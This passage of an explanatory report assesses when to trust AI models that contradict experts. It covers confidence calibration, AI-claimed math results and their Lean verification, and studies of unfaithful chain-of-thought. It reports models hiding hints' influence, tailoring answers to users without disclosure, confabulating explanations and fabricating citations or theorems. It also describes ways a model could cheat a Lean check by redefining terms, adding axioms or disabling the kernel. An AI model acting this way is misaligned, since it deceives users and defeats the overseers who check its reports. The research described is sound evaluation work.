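With only eight problems rated in the 0.80s, the 95% interval for the true success rate runs from about 14% to 69%, which is too wide to tell whether the model is more likely to succeed or fail on such a problem. It solved two of the 42 problems rated in the 0.50s, which gives an interval of about 1% to 16%. A reader can be fairly confident that a conjecture rated in the 0.80s is more likely to be solved than one rated in the 0.50s, but can't conclude much more.

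The 0.90s band contains only one problem, which was not solved. Literal recalibration would therefore turn a stated 0.90 into zero, which is lower than the 38% for a stated 0.82. Merging the top two bands gives three of nine, or 33%. Another remedy is to pull each band's rate toward the overall rate of 10.3% by adding imaginary problems solved at that rate. Adding ten to the 0.80s band turns three of eight into about four of 18, or 22%. The choice of ten is arbitrary. Adding more would bring the result closer to 10%, and fewer closer to 38%.

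Replacing each of the 87 stated probabilities with the success rate of its band lowers the Brier score from 0.351 to 0.083. Giving every problem the overall success rate of 10.3% would lower it to 0.093, so nearly all of the improvement comes from lowering the probabilities, and the model's ranking of the problems adds little. Even 0.083 is too optimistic, because the success rates come from the same problems they are scored on.

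These rates come from one model using a particular set of tools on problems it chose itself, so the 37.5% doesn't apply to a model that contradicts cardiologists with 0.82 confidence.

### Successes without a count of failures

Most companies that announce solved problems don't say how many the model attempted. Adamczewski and Bloom (2026) note in *FrontierMath Erdős* that the mathematician Terence Tao complained in a 2026 lecture that "successes are announced and failures are not". They built a test that counts both. Bloom, who runs a website cataloguing the questions left by the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős, chose 68 open ones that he considered especially interesting and difficult. Five AI models each had one attempt and up to $300 of computing per problem, and had to prove or disprove the conjecture in Lean. GPT-6 Astra solved two (3%), and the other four solved none.

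The test probably understates the models' mathematical ability. A model can find a correct argument but fail to translate it into Lean, particularly if the argument uses standard theorems that Lean's library doesn't yet contain. The problems were also meant to be hard. An earlier sweep used the 353 statements from Erdős problems that volunteers had already formalised, and the system resolved nine. These belonged to seven problems, of which Adamczewski and Bloom consider four unambiguously solved. The system settled the other three only in part, for a variant, or under a disputed reading.

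Tony Feng and colleagues saw a similar narrowing in a study published in early 2026. They ran Google's Gemini on 700 Erdős problems, and only 13, fewer than 2%, remained after checking. Jiang, Liang and colleagues (2026) point out in *From Solvers to Research* that such studies also have to separate new arguments from solutions already in the literature.

In October 2025, Kevin Weil, a manager at OpenAI, wrote that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten previously unsolved Erdős problems. Thomas Bloom, who runs the Erdős Problems website, replied that "open" on his site meant only that he personally did not know of a solution. According to The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened*, GPT-5 had located published work that Bloom had missed, and the researchers withdrew the claim. GPT-5 was right that solutions existed, but it had not produced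 new mathematics. When a model's answer is described as solving a "previously unsolved" problem, a good first check is to search older papers for the solution.

#### First Proof

First Proof is a project in which mathematicians give AI systems problems that arose in their own research and that they have solved but not published. In the first round, in February 2026, the organisers tested language models on ten problems. The models produced a confident proof for every one, and two were correct, according to Scientific American's *AI just got its toughest math test yet*. A nearly identical proof of one of those two already existed.

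OpenAI ran an unreleased model on the same ten problems, with some human guidance and, for some problems, a choice among several attempts. Its chief scientist said that six of the ten solutions had a high chance of being correct. Within a week the company had lowered this to at least five. In *Our First Proof submissions* (2026), OpenAI wrote that it had thought its solution to the second problem was likely correct but, after the organisers' commentary and analysis by other mathematicians, now believed it was wrong. This was overconfidence on the part of the company's staff, who had seen the proof and found it convincing. The model's own stated confidence isn't on record.

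The organisers ran the second round more strictly. In *First Proof Second Batch*, Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) ran four AI systems on ten new problems without human help. Two or three specialists refereed each solution without knowing which system had written it. Seven of the ten problems received at least one passing solution. The referees passed 17 of the 39 submissions (44%), found that three needed major repairs and rejected 19. One system solved a problem about random processes with an approach that differed from the human solution and impressed all three referees.

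Some of the rejected proofs were confidently wrong. ChatGPT 5.5 Pro quoted a theorem from an earlier paper by Larry Guth, who had set the problem, and deduced the answer from it in a few lines. Guth's paper contains no such theorem. On the problem about random processes, the same model claimed a complete proof but treated a result that holds almost everywhere as if it held everywhere. Abouzaid and colleagues note that a non-expert would struggle to find this error. Another system tried to prove that a structure can't exist, although it does.

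In other failed submissions, the systems acknowledged what was missing. On Guth's problem, one system made real progress and said clearly that it had not proved the result. The prompt that OpenAI supplied for ChatGPT 5.5 Pro told it not to return until it had a complete proof. This may have discouraged it from admitting failure, though the test didn't compare prompts. The referees also noticed that the systems often worked through routine steps in great detail and then skipped the hardest one, claiming that it followed from "standard arguments" or citing a paper that didn't contain it. A reader who can't judge the whole proof can still check how much space the hardest step gets.

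#### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematical manuscripts that an unreleased model had written, covering 372 groups of results. According to Mint, the company withdrew three of them the next day because a sign error invalidated an argument in one and affected two related papers. It also revised 14 others to fix problems with proofs, statements, hypotheses or citations.

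The 17 withdrawn or revised manuscripts are 2.4% of the total, but that figure doesn't measure the error rate, because mathematicians could read only a small fraction of the release in that time. Infobae reports that about 42% of the main results came with a Lean proof. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most of the results to be correct or fixable and some to contain errors, possibly serious ones. He is most concerned about the proofs without a Lean version. He also argues that OpenAI should publish the problems its model failed to solve, which the company says number in the thousands.

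Several mathematicians doubted that anyone at OpenAI had thought of some of the questions, because the questions were so specialised or so contrary to what experts believed. They suggested that the model had posed its own questions, and OpenAI didn't respond when asked. If the mathematicians are right, many of the disagreements with experts in the release may be ones the model selected because it could prove them. Their success rate would then be weak evidence of how often the model is right when it disagrees with experts on a question that someone else chose.

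### Conjectures that fell

Several results in 2026 did contradict what specialists believed. One concerned the unit-distance problem, which asks how many pairs among $n$ points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. Erdős conjectured that the maximum grows only slightly faster than $n$. On 20 May, OpenAI announced that one of its models had disproved the conjecture. Adamczewski and Bloom consider the result a watershed, because the problem was famous in its field and many papers had made partial progress on it.

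The model used known mathematical tools in an area where nobody seems to have applied them before. Melanie Matchett Wood of Harvard says in Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI's biggest math breakthrough yet* that belief in the conjecture probably held people back. If specialists mostly try to prove a conjecture, years of work without a counterexample are weaker evidence for it than they seem.

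Two months later, Alpöge presented a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture in three dimensions, which he said he had found using Claude Fable 5. Under the conjecture, if a certain determinant built from a polynomial map's derivatives is a non-zero constant, another polynomial map can undo it. Adamczewski and Bloom list the result among recent examples of AI systems solving open problems. Although the conjecture had been open for decades, an explicit counterexample is easy to test, because software can multiply out the polynomials to see whether the determinant is a non-zero constant, then check whether the map sends two different points to the same place.

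Some counterexamples need only a calculator. While listing its 100 conjectures, ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra disproved one by the mathematicians Angenent, Daskalopoulos and Sesum. They had proposed that a certain weighted surface area of a convex shape is less than 2 in every dimension. For a cube in $d$ dimensions that extends a distance $a$ from its centre in each direction, the weighted area is

$$2d\,e^{-a^2/4}\,\mathrm{erf}(a/2)^{d-1}$$

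where erf is a standard function available in any spreadsheet. With $d = 9$ and $a = 2.4$, this is $18 \times 0.2369 \times 0.4716$, or about 2.01. A reader who can check this doesn't need to know anything about the model's record or its confidence.

Longer arguments take much more work to check. In August, OpenAI published ten results, one of which contradicted Connes's rigidity conjecture that certain infinite groups can be recovered from algebras built from them. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *A Human Audit of OpenAI's AI-Generated Mathematical Proofs*, examined 18 assessments of the ten results and found no confirmed error in any main theorem. They caution that the assessments vary in depth, and one reviewer asked for major revision of an argument that was too compressed to check. The mathematician Zhou had independently constructed a counterexample to Connes's conjecture, also with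 help from an OpenAI model, so the conjecture would be false even if OpenAI's own proof had a flaw.

An expert's rejection of a model's proof also needs checking. One reviewer in the audit reported that a proof confused the probability of success with the probability of failure, but the objection was wrong. The manuscript marked failure with a bar over a symbol, and the software that extracted text from the PDF had dropped the bar.

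The beliefs disproved in these cases were conjectures, which mathematicians knew they hadn't proved. None of the cases overturned an accepted theorem. The cases also don't show how often a model's disproofs are right, because the companies haven't said how many conjectures their models tried to disprove.

### The Exponential Time Hypothesis

The most consequential disproof concerns 3-SAT, a central problem in theoretical computer science. The task is to decide whether $n$ variables can be set to true or false so that they satisfy a list of conditions, each involving three variables. Trying every combination takes about $2^n$ steps, and cleverer algorithms reduce the exponent. The Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH), which Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi introduced in 1999, is that for some fixed $c > 0$, every algorithm for 3-SAT needs at least $2^{cn}$ steps in the worst case.

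OpenAI's algorithm needs about

$$2^{O(n \log\log n / \sqrt{\log n})}$$

steps, according to Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026). The exponent per variable is proportional to $\log\log n/\sqrt{\log n}$, which shrinks toward zero as $n$ grows and so eventually falls below any fixed $c$. It shrinks very slowly. With logarithms to base 2 and the hidden constant ignored, it is 0.75 for $2^{64}$ variables and still about 0.16 for $2^{6000}$. *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm* (2026) estimates that no algorithm of the same type could beat the best existing ones below about $2^{6000}$ variables, a number with some 1,800 digits. The hypothesis can be false without anyone being able to solve a real problem faster.

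According to Enter.co's *OpenAI dice que su IA refutó la Hipótesis del Tiempo Exponencial*, OpenAI says that its model found the proof on 16 October and that it verified the proof in Lean the next day. The company announced the result on 26 October. Root.cz's *OpenAI zveřejnila důkaz vyvracející hypotézu exponenciálního času* notes that the Lean version certifies a slightly slower algorithm than the paper describes, but one still fast enough to refute the Exponential Time Hypothesis. Anthropic then released its own proof, and computer scientists Ryan O'Donnell and Shiva Kintali wrote simpler versions.

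Specialists accepted the result quickly, though some had reservations. The Computational Complexity post of 28 October says that its author had not verified the proof but considered it safe to assume that the hypothesis was "toast". *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH* (Brunner, Demaine and colleagues, 2026) treats the hypothesis as false. *Monotone Local Search with Sample-Dependent Running Times* (2026), also from November, says only that the preprints "claim to refute" it, and Eurasia Review's *Can AI Really Find The Best Answer?* still described the results as claims in early December.

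Impagliazzo, Paturi and Ryan Williams of MIT agreed to lead an independent examination, but wrote that their participation should not be taken as certification. Even without their verdict, the hypothesis is very likely false, because there is a Lean proof and several written proofs, and people had to understand the argument to simplify two of the written ones. Anthropic's proof is weaker evidence than a fully independent one would be, since it appeared after OpenAI's.

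The disproof went against what most of the field assumed, but the experts hadn't been unanimous either. Williams had long doubted the hypothesis, while Paturi was surprised by the result, according to The News International's *AI models challenge one of Computer Science's biggest assumptions*.

Much of the existing work can also survive a correct dissent. Brunner and colleagues show that a weaker assumption can replace ETH in the usual arguments. It states that no algorithm solves 3-SAT in $2^{n^{1-\varepsilon}}$ steps for any fixed $\varepsilon > 0$. OpenAI's algorithm is slower than that, so it doesn't contradict the assumption, and many results that relied on ETH still hold in a weaker form. Even so, Daniel Lokshtanov of the University of California, Santa Barbara, said that around 50 of his papers might need re-examination or become irrelevant, according to NDTV's *AI May Have Disproved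 A 27-Year-Old Computer Science Theory*.

### What a computer-checked proof settles

Lean contains a small program, the kernel, that checks whether each step of a proof follows from the axioms and earlier steps. Once the kernel accepts a proof, the proof's length and difficulty no longer matter. Alpöge's proof of the Riemann Hypothesis is about 17 million lines of Lean, far more than anyone could read. The day after his announcement, the non-profit that develops Lean ran the code through its checker and declared "full confidence" in the proof. Programmers have also written kernels in several languages, so a bug in one is unlikely to be in the others.

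The kernel can't check whether the formal statement means what mathematicians meant. Both of the flawed questions in the study of 100 conjectures have complete Lean proofs with no extra assumptions, but the proofs are of statements that nobody intended to ask about. To catch such mistakes, Khaitan and colleagues had one model translate each Lean statement back into English and another compare the translation with the original conjecture. In earlier drafts, this exposed one statement that was missing a rescaling, which could have made it trivially true, and another that had lost part of its conclusion. But the comparison could not have caught a condition that was already missing from the original question.

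A proof may also depend on assumptions that the kernel doesn't check. Lean's library lacks much of advanced geometry, so Khaitan and colleagues added some of the facts they needed as named hypotheses. Their abstract says that this affects a couple of questions, but their appendix lists results taken as hypotheses for eight of the nine solved problems, and standard formulas built into the definitions for the ninth. Most of these are established results, so the solutions are probably right, but Lean has confirmed only that they follow from those results.

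Models can also cheat by changing the definition of a term in the conjecture until the conjecture becomes trivial, adding the desired conclusion as an axiom, or switching off the kernel. Adamczewski and Bloom guard against this with a separate program that compares the submitted statement with a trusted copy, allows only Lean's three standard axioms and reruns the whole proof through the kernel. Without similar checks, a claim that "the proof compiles" does not rule out cheating.

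On 8 September 2026, OpenAI announced that about 10,000 AI agents had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, one of seven for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million each, by proving that the equations describing how fluids flow can break down, with part of an idealised fluid speeding up without limit. According to Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems*, the agents found a proof in 88 hours, and another model formalised it in 17 more. Even a sound Lean proof, however, may not verify the paper published with it. The mathematician Diego Córdoba says that ten years earlier "nobody believed" in such a breakdown. Opinion had begun to shift after a related result in 2013, so the proof contradicted an old consensus more than a current one.

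A month later, a team led by Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge showed that the Lean code doesn't match the argument in the paper, as Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up* reports. Hansen thinks the code does solve the Navier–Stokes problem, but by a different proof, and OpenAI says its models may have found two proofs. The result is therefore probably correct, but nobody has machine-checked the argument in the paper.

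Companies can also announce more than the formal proof establishes. Sienicki and Sienicki recommend comparing the statement in Lean, the theorem in the paper, and the achievement that the company advertises. On 24 November, OpenAI published a preprint claiming that the number of steps needed to multiply two $n \times n$ matrices grows as $n^{2.25}$ and no more slowly. Many researchers had expected the exponent to be 2, so this would be another disagreement with experts. According to Fakti.bg's *OpenAI model solves 50-year-old computer science problem*, the Lean code covers only part of the matrix result. The paper also relies on a new lower bound for a different problem, open since the early 1970s, and the code does not fully verify that bound. OpenAI hadn't drawn attention to the bound, and two outside researchers noticed it while reading the paper.

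## Whether the model's stated reasons are its real reasons

A model that contradicts the experts usually gives a few paragraphs of reasons and some references rather than a proof that a computer can check. Readers take these reasons as an account of how the model reached its answer. Researchers have several ways of testing such accounts, and a substantial share fail. A false account doesn't make the answer wrong, but it makes the reasons weaker evidence than they look.

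### Confabulation, lying and honest mistakes

A confabulated justification is a plausible explanation that does not describe what produced the answer. The word comes from the study of patients with certain brain lesions, who give confident, sensible but false explanations of their own behaviour. *Coherent Without Grounding, Grounded Without Success* (2026) points out that these patients aren't lying, because they believe their explanations. In 1977 the psychologists Nisbett and Wilson showed that healthy people also confabulate, often explaining why they preferred one item to another with reasons that played no part in the choice.

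In *Do Models Know Why They Changed Their Mind?* (2026), researchers gave eight models text that conflicted with what the models had learned. For a question about The Hague, the text pointed to Douglas County. Llama 4 Maverick adopted that answer and wrote that there is "indeed a The Hague, a village in Nebraska", though no such village exists. It presented the supplied answer as something it had found out independently. Depending on the model, between 3.6% and 15.2% of the answers that followed the text contained a claim of this kind. These rates are overestimates, because manual review found that about 40% of the flagged cases were false alarms.

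Lying requires the speaker to believe that the claim is false, as Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025) note in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive*. An honest but mistaken argument contains an error, but the model did reach its answer through that argument. Suppose a model contradicts most cardiologists by answering that a drug is useless, and cites a trial. If it misread the trial's results table and based its answer on that misreading, the argument is honest but mistaken. If it understood the trial correctly and deliberately misreported it, it lied. If the answer came from the sceptical tone of the user's question and the model added the trial afterwards, the justification is confabulated, even if the trial exists and the model describes it accurately.

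If a model's answer relied on a misread table, pointing out the error should change the answer. But refuting a confabulated reason doesn't remove the real cause of the answer, so the model can keep its answer and give another reason.

### Planting a hint

Researchers can test whether a model states its real reasons by adding something to the prompt that influences its answer, then checking whether its explanation mentions the addition. Turpin and colleagues did this in 2023 with additions such as an answer suggested by a supposed expert. According to *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026), these additions shifted the models' answers, but the models' explanations never mentioned them.

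In 2025, Anthropic applied the test to reasoning models, using six kinds of hint. Young reports that when a hint had influenced the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in 25% of cases and DeepSeek-R1 in 39%. Explanations that left out the hint tended to be longer than those that mentioned it.

Young repeated the test on 12 open-weight models with 498 multiple-choice questions. Each model answered a question without a hint, then with a hint that pointed to a wrong option. One hint claimed that a Stanford professor in the subject believed the option was correct. Young counted a hint as influential only if the model switched to the hinted option, which happened 10,276 times. Another model then read the reasoning to see whether it acknowledged the hint.

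The models acknowledged the influence in 69.7% of the influenced cases, with rates ranging from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. They acknowledged a supposedly stolen answer key 79.4% of the time, a professor's opinion 53.9%, and a claim about their own earlier answer only 35.5%.

DeepSeek-R1's rate of acknowledging hints was 74.8% in Young's test, nearly twice its rate in Anthropic's. Young's hints were more explicit, his standard for acknowledgement was broader, and DeepSeek may have updated the model between the two tests. A second way of scoring the same responses raised the overall rate from 69.7% to 82.6%. The differences between models and between hints are therefore more informative than any single percentage.

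Young also searched for keywords that referred to the hints and found them in about 87.5% of the reasoning that models wrote before answering, but in only 28.6% of the final answers. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B the figures were 93% and 0%, so someone who read only its final answers would almost never learn that a hint had changed them.

An assistant with access to a user's messages and files can pick up hints about the user's opinions from them, without a researcher supplying any. Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models*, gave 15 open-weight models cues about a person's preferences, including whether the person was sceptical or deferential. Some cues were plain summaries and others were raw material such as emails or browsing history. They arrived either in the user's message or through a software tool that the model appeared to have called.

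Gema and colleagues asked whether the reasoning recorded a decision to tailor the answer. That is stricter than asking whether it mentioned the cue, since a model can note a preference once and then argue for it throughout as if on the merits. If $F$ is the share of answers that follow the preference and $V$ is the share of those whose reasoning records the decision, the share that models tailor without disclosing it is

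$$U = F(1-V)$$

Across the test conditions, between 43% and 58% of answers followed the preference. If half the answers follow it and the models record that decision in their reasoning in 60% of those cases, 20% of all answers are tailored without disclosure. All 15 models recorded the decision less often when the cue came through a tool than when it was in the message, and less often when they had to infer the preference. Telling the models that someone would monitor their reasoning changed the gap between tool and message by at most 7 points.

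The test used questions on which the model took no firm position without a cue, so the effect is probably smaller where the model has strong evidence. Still, if a model contradicts a doctor after reading a patient's angry emails about doctors, the emails may have influenced its answer even if it cites only trials. The patient can test this by asking the same question in a new chat, without the emails.

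*Do Frontier Models Seek Safety Evidence Before Acting?* (2026) found similar omissions in the leading commercial models GPT-5.5, o3, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.8. The researchers changed details of scenarios they gave the models, and the models' explanations left out some changes that had substantially altered their decisions. The researchers don't conclude that models are especially blind to changes in how a passage reads, because they caution that a changed number is easier to name.

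*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) objects that written reasoning can be faithful without mentioning the hint. A hint might prompt a model to look for points in favour of an option, write them down and then choose the option because of them. Those points would be real but incomplete reasons. Angdembay, Aryal and Rahimi (2026), in *Two Regimes of Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness*, cite evidence that unmentioned hints do work through the written reasoning in this way. The omission still matters to someone weighing a model's disagreement with an expert, because the model collected points for a conclusion that the hint had suggested.

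### Cutting or corrupting the reasoning

In 2023, Lanham and colleagues tested whether a model's answer depends on its written reasoning by changing the steps and keeping the question the same. For example, if a model wrote eight steps and answered B, they might delete everything after the second step and make it answer at once, or insert a mistake into the fourth step and let it continue. They argued that if the answer was still B, the model probably wrote the reasoning to fit an answer it would have given anyway.

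Models often keep writing well after further reasoning has stopped mattering. In *Your Models Have Thought Enough* (2025), researchers kept only the first quarter of the reasoning, and nearly half of the originally correct solutions remained correct. Keeping three quarters barely reduced accuracy. In *Beyond the Commitment Boundary* (2026), researchers altered numbers in the reasoning of models such as OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b. Alterations before a certain point often changed the answer, but later ones had little effect. After that point, the models often challenged or rechecked their own answers.

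Those passages are relevant to a rule from the philosophy of disagreement, which lets a reader count repeated checks in a model's favour if the model really made them. A sentence such as "I verified this a second way" is poor evidence that the model made a check that could have changed its answer. The output of a program that the model ran is better evidence, because the reader can rerun the program.

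Cutting or corrupting a model's written reasoning can also mislead the researcher. Many worked solutions end with a line such as "The answer is 12", and *The Last Word Often Wins* (2026) reports that open-weight models of up to 32 billion parameters tend to follow that line even if it contradicts the steps. If a researcher corrupts the end of the reasoning and the answer changes, the steps seem to have mattered, but the model may only have followed the answer line. Removing only that line made the smallest model in the study nearly 20 times less sensitive to corruption at the end.

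An unchanged answer is also ambiguous. *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) describes models that gave the right answer after researchers corrupted their reasoning, even when the researchers also removed the question so that the models couldn't solve it again from scratch. The models were apparently correcting the error, which suggests they were using the reasoning.

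Angdembay and colleagues compared a version of the step-removal test with human labels of explanations as faithful or unfaithful. The test's AUROC was 0.349, worse than chance, so it tended to score genuine reasoning as less faithful than rationalisation. They suggest that a model that has really solved a problem can recover the answer when a step is missing, whereas a rationalisation works only with all its steps.

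The human labels themselves are informative. They cover 1,303 explanations from four models, which in the table below divide by whether the answer was right:

| | Faithful explanation | Unfaithful explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Right answer | 682 | 107 |
| Wrong answer | 281 | 233 |

Answers were right 71% of the time when the explanation was faithful and 31% of the time when it was unfaithful. Unfaithful explanations were about 3.3 times as common among wrong answers as among right ones. If that ratio applied to the earlier example of a model with a 37% chance of being right against the experts, learning that its explanation was unfaithful would lower that chance to about 15%.

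Unfaithful explanations are hard to detect. Angdembay and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini read the explanations and score how unfaithful they seemed. The scores were less accurate for wrong answers (AUROC 0.679) than for right ones (0.830), though detection matters most for wrong answers. In one of their examples, Llama-3.1-8B first got an algebra problem wrong. After a hint at the correct option, it wrote a flawless derivation of that option without mentioning the hint. The four models are small or from 2025 or earlier, so the 3.3 figure may not hold for current ones.

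### Comparing the explanation with the computation

In a few cases, researchers have looked inside a model to see what it computed. For *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues built a more readable copy of Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small Anthropic model. The copy's parts often correspond to recognisable ideas. The researchers traced which parts contributed to an answer, then tested some of their findings by suppressing those parts in the original model.

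When the model added 36 and 59, one pathway estimated that the sum was near 92, and another worked out that a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 ends in 5. Combining the two gave 95. When Lindsey and colleagues asked the model how it got the answer, it replied that it had added the ones, "carried the 1" and added the tens. They also traced the sum in this conversation and found the same two pathways.

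The researchers attribute the mismatch between how the model adds and how it explains addition to two separate kinds of learning. The model learned to explain addition by imitating explanations people had written, but it learned to add through training that adjusted its internal connections until its answers were right, and nothing in that process required its explanations to match its method.

Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) gives two more examples. For a problem that needed the square root of 0.64, the model's written steps matched its internal ones. For a problem that needed the cosine of a large number, the model wrote that it had done a calculation, but the researchers found no evidence that it had. When they hinted at the answer, the model sometimes worked backwards to find intermediate steps that would lead to it.

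Lindsey and colleagues got satisfying insight from the method on only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they chose successful cases to publish. The method also captures only part of the model's computation, so not finding a step is weaker evidence than finding one. The examples show that a fluent and correct explanation can be a false account of how the model computed its answer, but not how often this happens.

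Asking the model to explain itself again doesn't replace such tracing. In *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026), researchers asked six leading models to pick out text by a young author, then told them the right answer and asked them to explain their reasoning. One model used a word such as "stereotype" in 68 of its 114 explanations, for instance when it said it had wrongly taken enthusiasm for sport as a sign of youth. The researchers regard these admissions as plausible text, not as a record of how the model made its judgements.

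A model's explanations still carry some information about its behaviour. In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026), researchers had models predict another model's answers with and without its explanations. The explanations improved predictions for every model tested and corrected about a third of the wrong predictions for the best ones.

A reader can test a stated reason by changing it. Suppose a model's stated reason for rejecting a consensus is that a trial lost a third of its participants. The reader can start a new chat, paste in a version of the trial with no dropouts, and ask again. If the model still rejects the consensus, the dropouts weren't the deciding reason. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) reports a related test, in which models were asked to edit a text so that their own decision about it would change. Larger models' edits succeeded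 more often. One style of prompt produced edits that looked more like human reasoning but changed the decisions less often, so asking for a better explanation can produce one that is more convincing but less accurate.

### References that a reader can look up

References are the easiest part of a justification to check, and current models still invent many of them. *Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models* (2026) reports fabrication rates from 10.2% to 98.4%, depending on the model. For the five models released in 2026, 35.3% of responses were fabricated references and 31.8% were correct in every detail. The rest included real papers with errors and refusals to answer. Most of the errors were in the author lists, where models gave the correct first author and invented the others.

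Claude Opus 4.8 had the lowest fabrication rate over all responses, but it answered only about half the time. If its rate was 10.2%, the bottom of the range, about a fifth of the references it gave were invented.

*How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (2026) reports that researchers in 2023 found that 55% of GPT-3.5's references and 18% of GPT-4's were invented. Those references came from short literature reviews on 42 topics, so comparing them with the newer biomedical figures doesn't show that models have become worse. *GhostCite* (2026) tested 13 models and found that the share of invalid citations ranged from 14% to 95%, and that online search made no consistent difference. *Unmediated AI-Assisted Scholarly Citations* (2026) notes that a model connected to a database of papers can still corrupt a record while processing the search results.

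When a model disagrees with experts, the references it gives may be less reliable than average. Earlier studies suggest that models fabricate more when training data on a subject is sparse, and that references become less reliable as questions become more specialised. A model often needs obscure papers to argue against the consensus, whereas it can cite famous ones to defend it.

A real paper may not support the claim it is cited for. On one earlier benchmark, even the best systems fully supported only about half of their answers with citations. The reader can check efficiently by asking the model for the exact sentence or table that supports its claim, then searching the paper for it. This also exposes invented theorems like those referees found in some First Proof solutions. A wrong list of coauthors does little harm to the argument, but if the paper doesn't exist or doesn't contain the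 finding, the reader should drop that part of the argument and return to the estimate they had before reading it.

### When a model can argue for either side

Whether an argument is confabulated matters less if the model could have written an equally good one for the opposite answer. A reader should multiply the odds by the argument's likelihood ratio, which is how many times as often right dissents come with such an argument as wrong ones do:

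$$\text{new odds} = \text{old odds} \times \frac{P(\text{argument} \mid \text{dissent right})}{P(\text{argument} \mid \text{dissent wrong})}$$

If the model produces a convincing case for 95% of its correct dissents and 90% of its wrong ones, a convincing case multiplies the odds that a dissent is right by 1.06. Starting from odds of 0.59 to 1, this raises the chance that the dissent is right from 37% to 38%.

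Models can write a case for a wrong answer on most questions. Nikeghbal, Kargaran and colleagues (2026), in *Who Flips?*, instructed seven models to argue for each wrong option on 2,052 multiple-choice questions. On 89% of the questions, GPT-5.1 knew the right answer and also wrote an argument for at least one wrong option. In a new session, the researchers showed each model its own argument after it had answered correctly. The models abandoned their correct answers between 17.5% and 97.3% of the time. GPT-5.1 did so 23.4% of the time, or 30.4% when told it had written the argument. The researchers had switched off the models' reasoning modes, so reasoning models may change their answers less often. A reader who doesn't know the right answer has less basis for resisting these arguments than a model that has just answered correctly.

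Carro and colleagues measured both sides of the ratio on 145 moral and other contested questions. Four models debated one another, with a weaker model as judge. The debaters won more often when they defended the view they had held beforehand, which pushes the ratio above 1. But when GPT-5 compared pairs of arguments by the same model, it rated the ones against that model's own view as better, particularly in clarity and relevance. A polished argument may therefore be no sign that the model holds the view. These questions had no settled answers, so the experiment can't show whether right answers attract better arguments than wrong ones.

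A reader can test a model's argument for its dissent by also asking for the opposite case. In one new chat, the model writes the strongest case for its dissent, and in another, the strongest case for the experts' view, at the same length and with the same demand for references. Someone who knows the field then reads both without knowing which view the model originally gave. If that person finds them equally convincing, the original argument should barely affect the reader's estimate of whether the model is right.

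Running the same procedure on questions with known answers puts a number on the ratio. Suppose the model writes 40 cases for right answers and 40 for wrong ones, and two people judge them:

| How the person judges | Accepts right cases | Accepts wrong cases | Ratio | Chance the dissent is right, from 37% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reads for plausibility | 38 | 36 | 1.06 | 38% |
| Checks every reference and calculation | 30 | 6 | 5 | 75% |

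The arguments are the same in both rows. The second person learns more from them by rejecting the wrong ones, but also rejects eight more of the right ones.

The ratio from such a test is probably a little too high. In the test, the model argues for wrong answers on request, whereas in a real dissent it would be defending its own answer, and Carro and colleagues found models more persuasive when they did that. Its wrong dissents may therefore be more persuasive than the wrong arguments it wrote for the practice questions.

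Using a model as the judge adds another weakness. *Replicating Human Motivated Reasoning Studies with LLMs* (2026) found that models' ratings of the arguments for and against a position matched their final opinions less closely than people's ratings matched theirs. A reader who uses a model anyway should give it the question and both cases in a single prompt. *Challenging the Evaluator* (2025) used this layout on the expectation that models give in more easily to a counterargument presented as a reply in conversation.

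### Reasons that count wherever they came from

One objection to all these tests is that an argument's validity doesn't depend on who produced it or how they reached it. Claude 3.5 Haiku did not add 36 and 59 by carrying the 1, but carrying the 1 shows that the sum is 95. A reader who follows the steps has a complete reason to believe the answer, and the model's real method is irrelevant. The same is true of the cube that disproved the surface-area conjecture and of the paper that overstated the size of its dataset a hundredfold.

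The objection is correct when the reader can check all of the support for a dissent, such as a counterexample, a calculation, a complete proof or a passage that contradicts a claim about its contents. The likelihood ratio can then be very large, because a wrong dissent almost never comes with a valid proof.

A correct citation settles less than a valid proof, because it shows only that a study reported a result. The model may have left out studies that found otherwise. Suppose a drug does nothing and researchers test it in 100 trials, using the usual 5% threshold for a significant effect in either direction. About two or three trials will show a significant benefit by chance, and a model can cite all of them accurately in support of a false claim. Asking the model for the opposite case helps, because it should then bring up some of the other trials. A systematic review that counted all the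 trials would be better.

The objection doesn't cover dissents that rest on judgement. When Claude Opus 4.8 described Finkelstein's tendon as intact, a patient couldn't confirm that from the report's wording, and a model can easily write a fluent description of healthy tissue for a torn tendon. The same problem applies to forecasts and to claims that the evidence is too weak to support the experts' conclusion. In such cases, the stated reasons help only if they are what produced the answer and reasons like them usually lead the model to right answers.

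Many dissents combine claims a reader can check with judgments the reader may be unable to assess. A model might show that the main result of one influential trial was miscalculated, which a reader can confirm with a spreadsheet, and then conclude that the treatment doesn't work because the remaining trials are unreliable. That conclusion still depends on the model's opinion of the other trials, and a reader who can't assess them should give that part of the argument a likelihood ratio close to 1.

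## Telling the model that experts disagree with it

A reader who can't judge a model's reasons can still test its answer by telling the model that experts hold the opposite view. If the model can distinguish its insights from its errors, it should give up most of its wrong answers and keep most of its right ones. Anyone can measure this selective revision on questions with known answers.

### The break-even ratio

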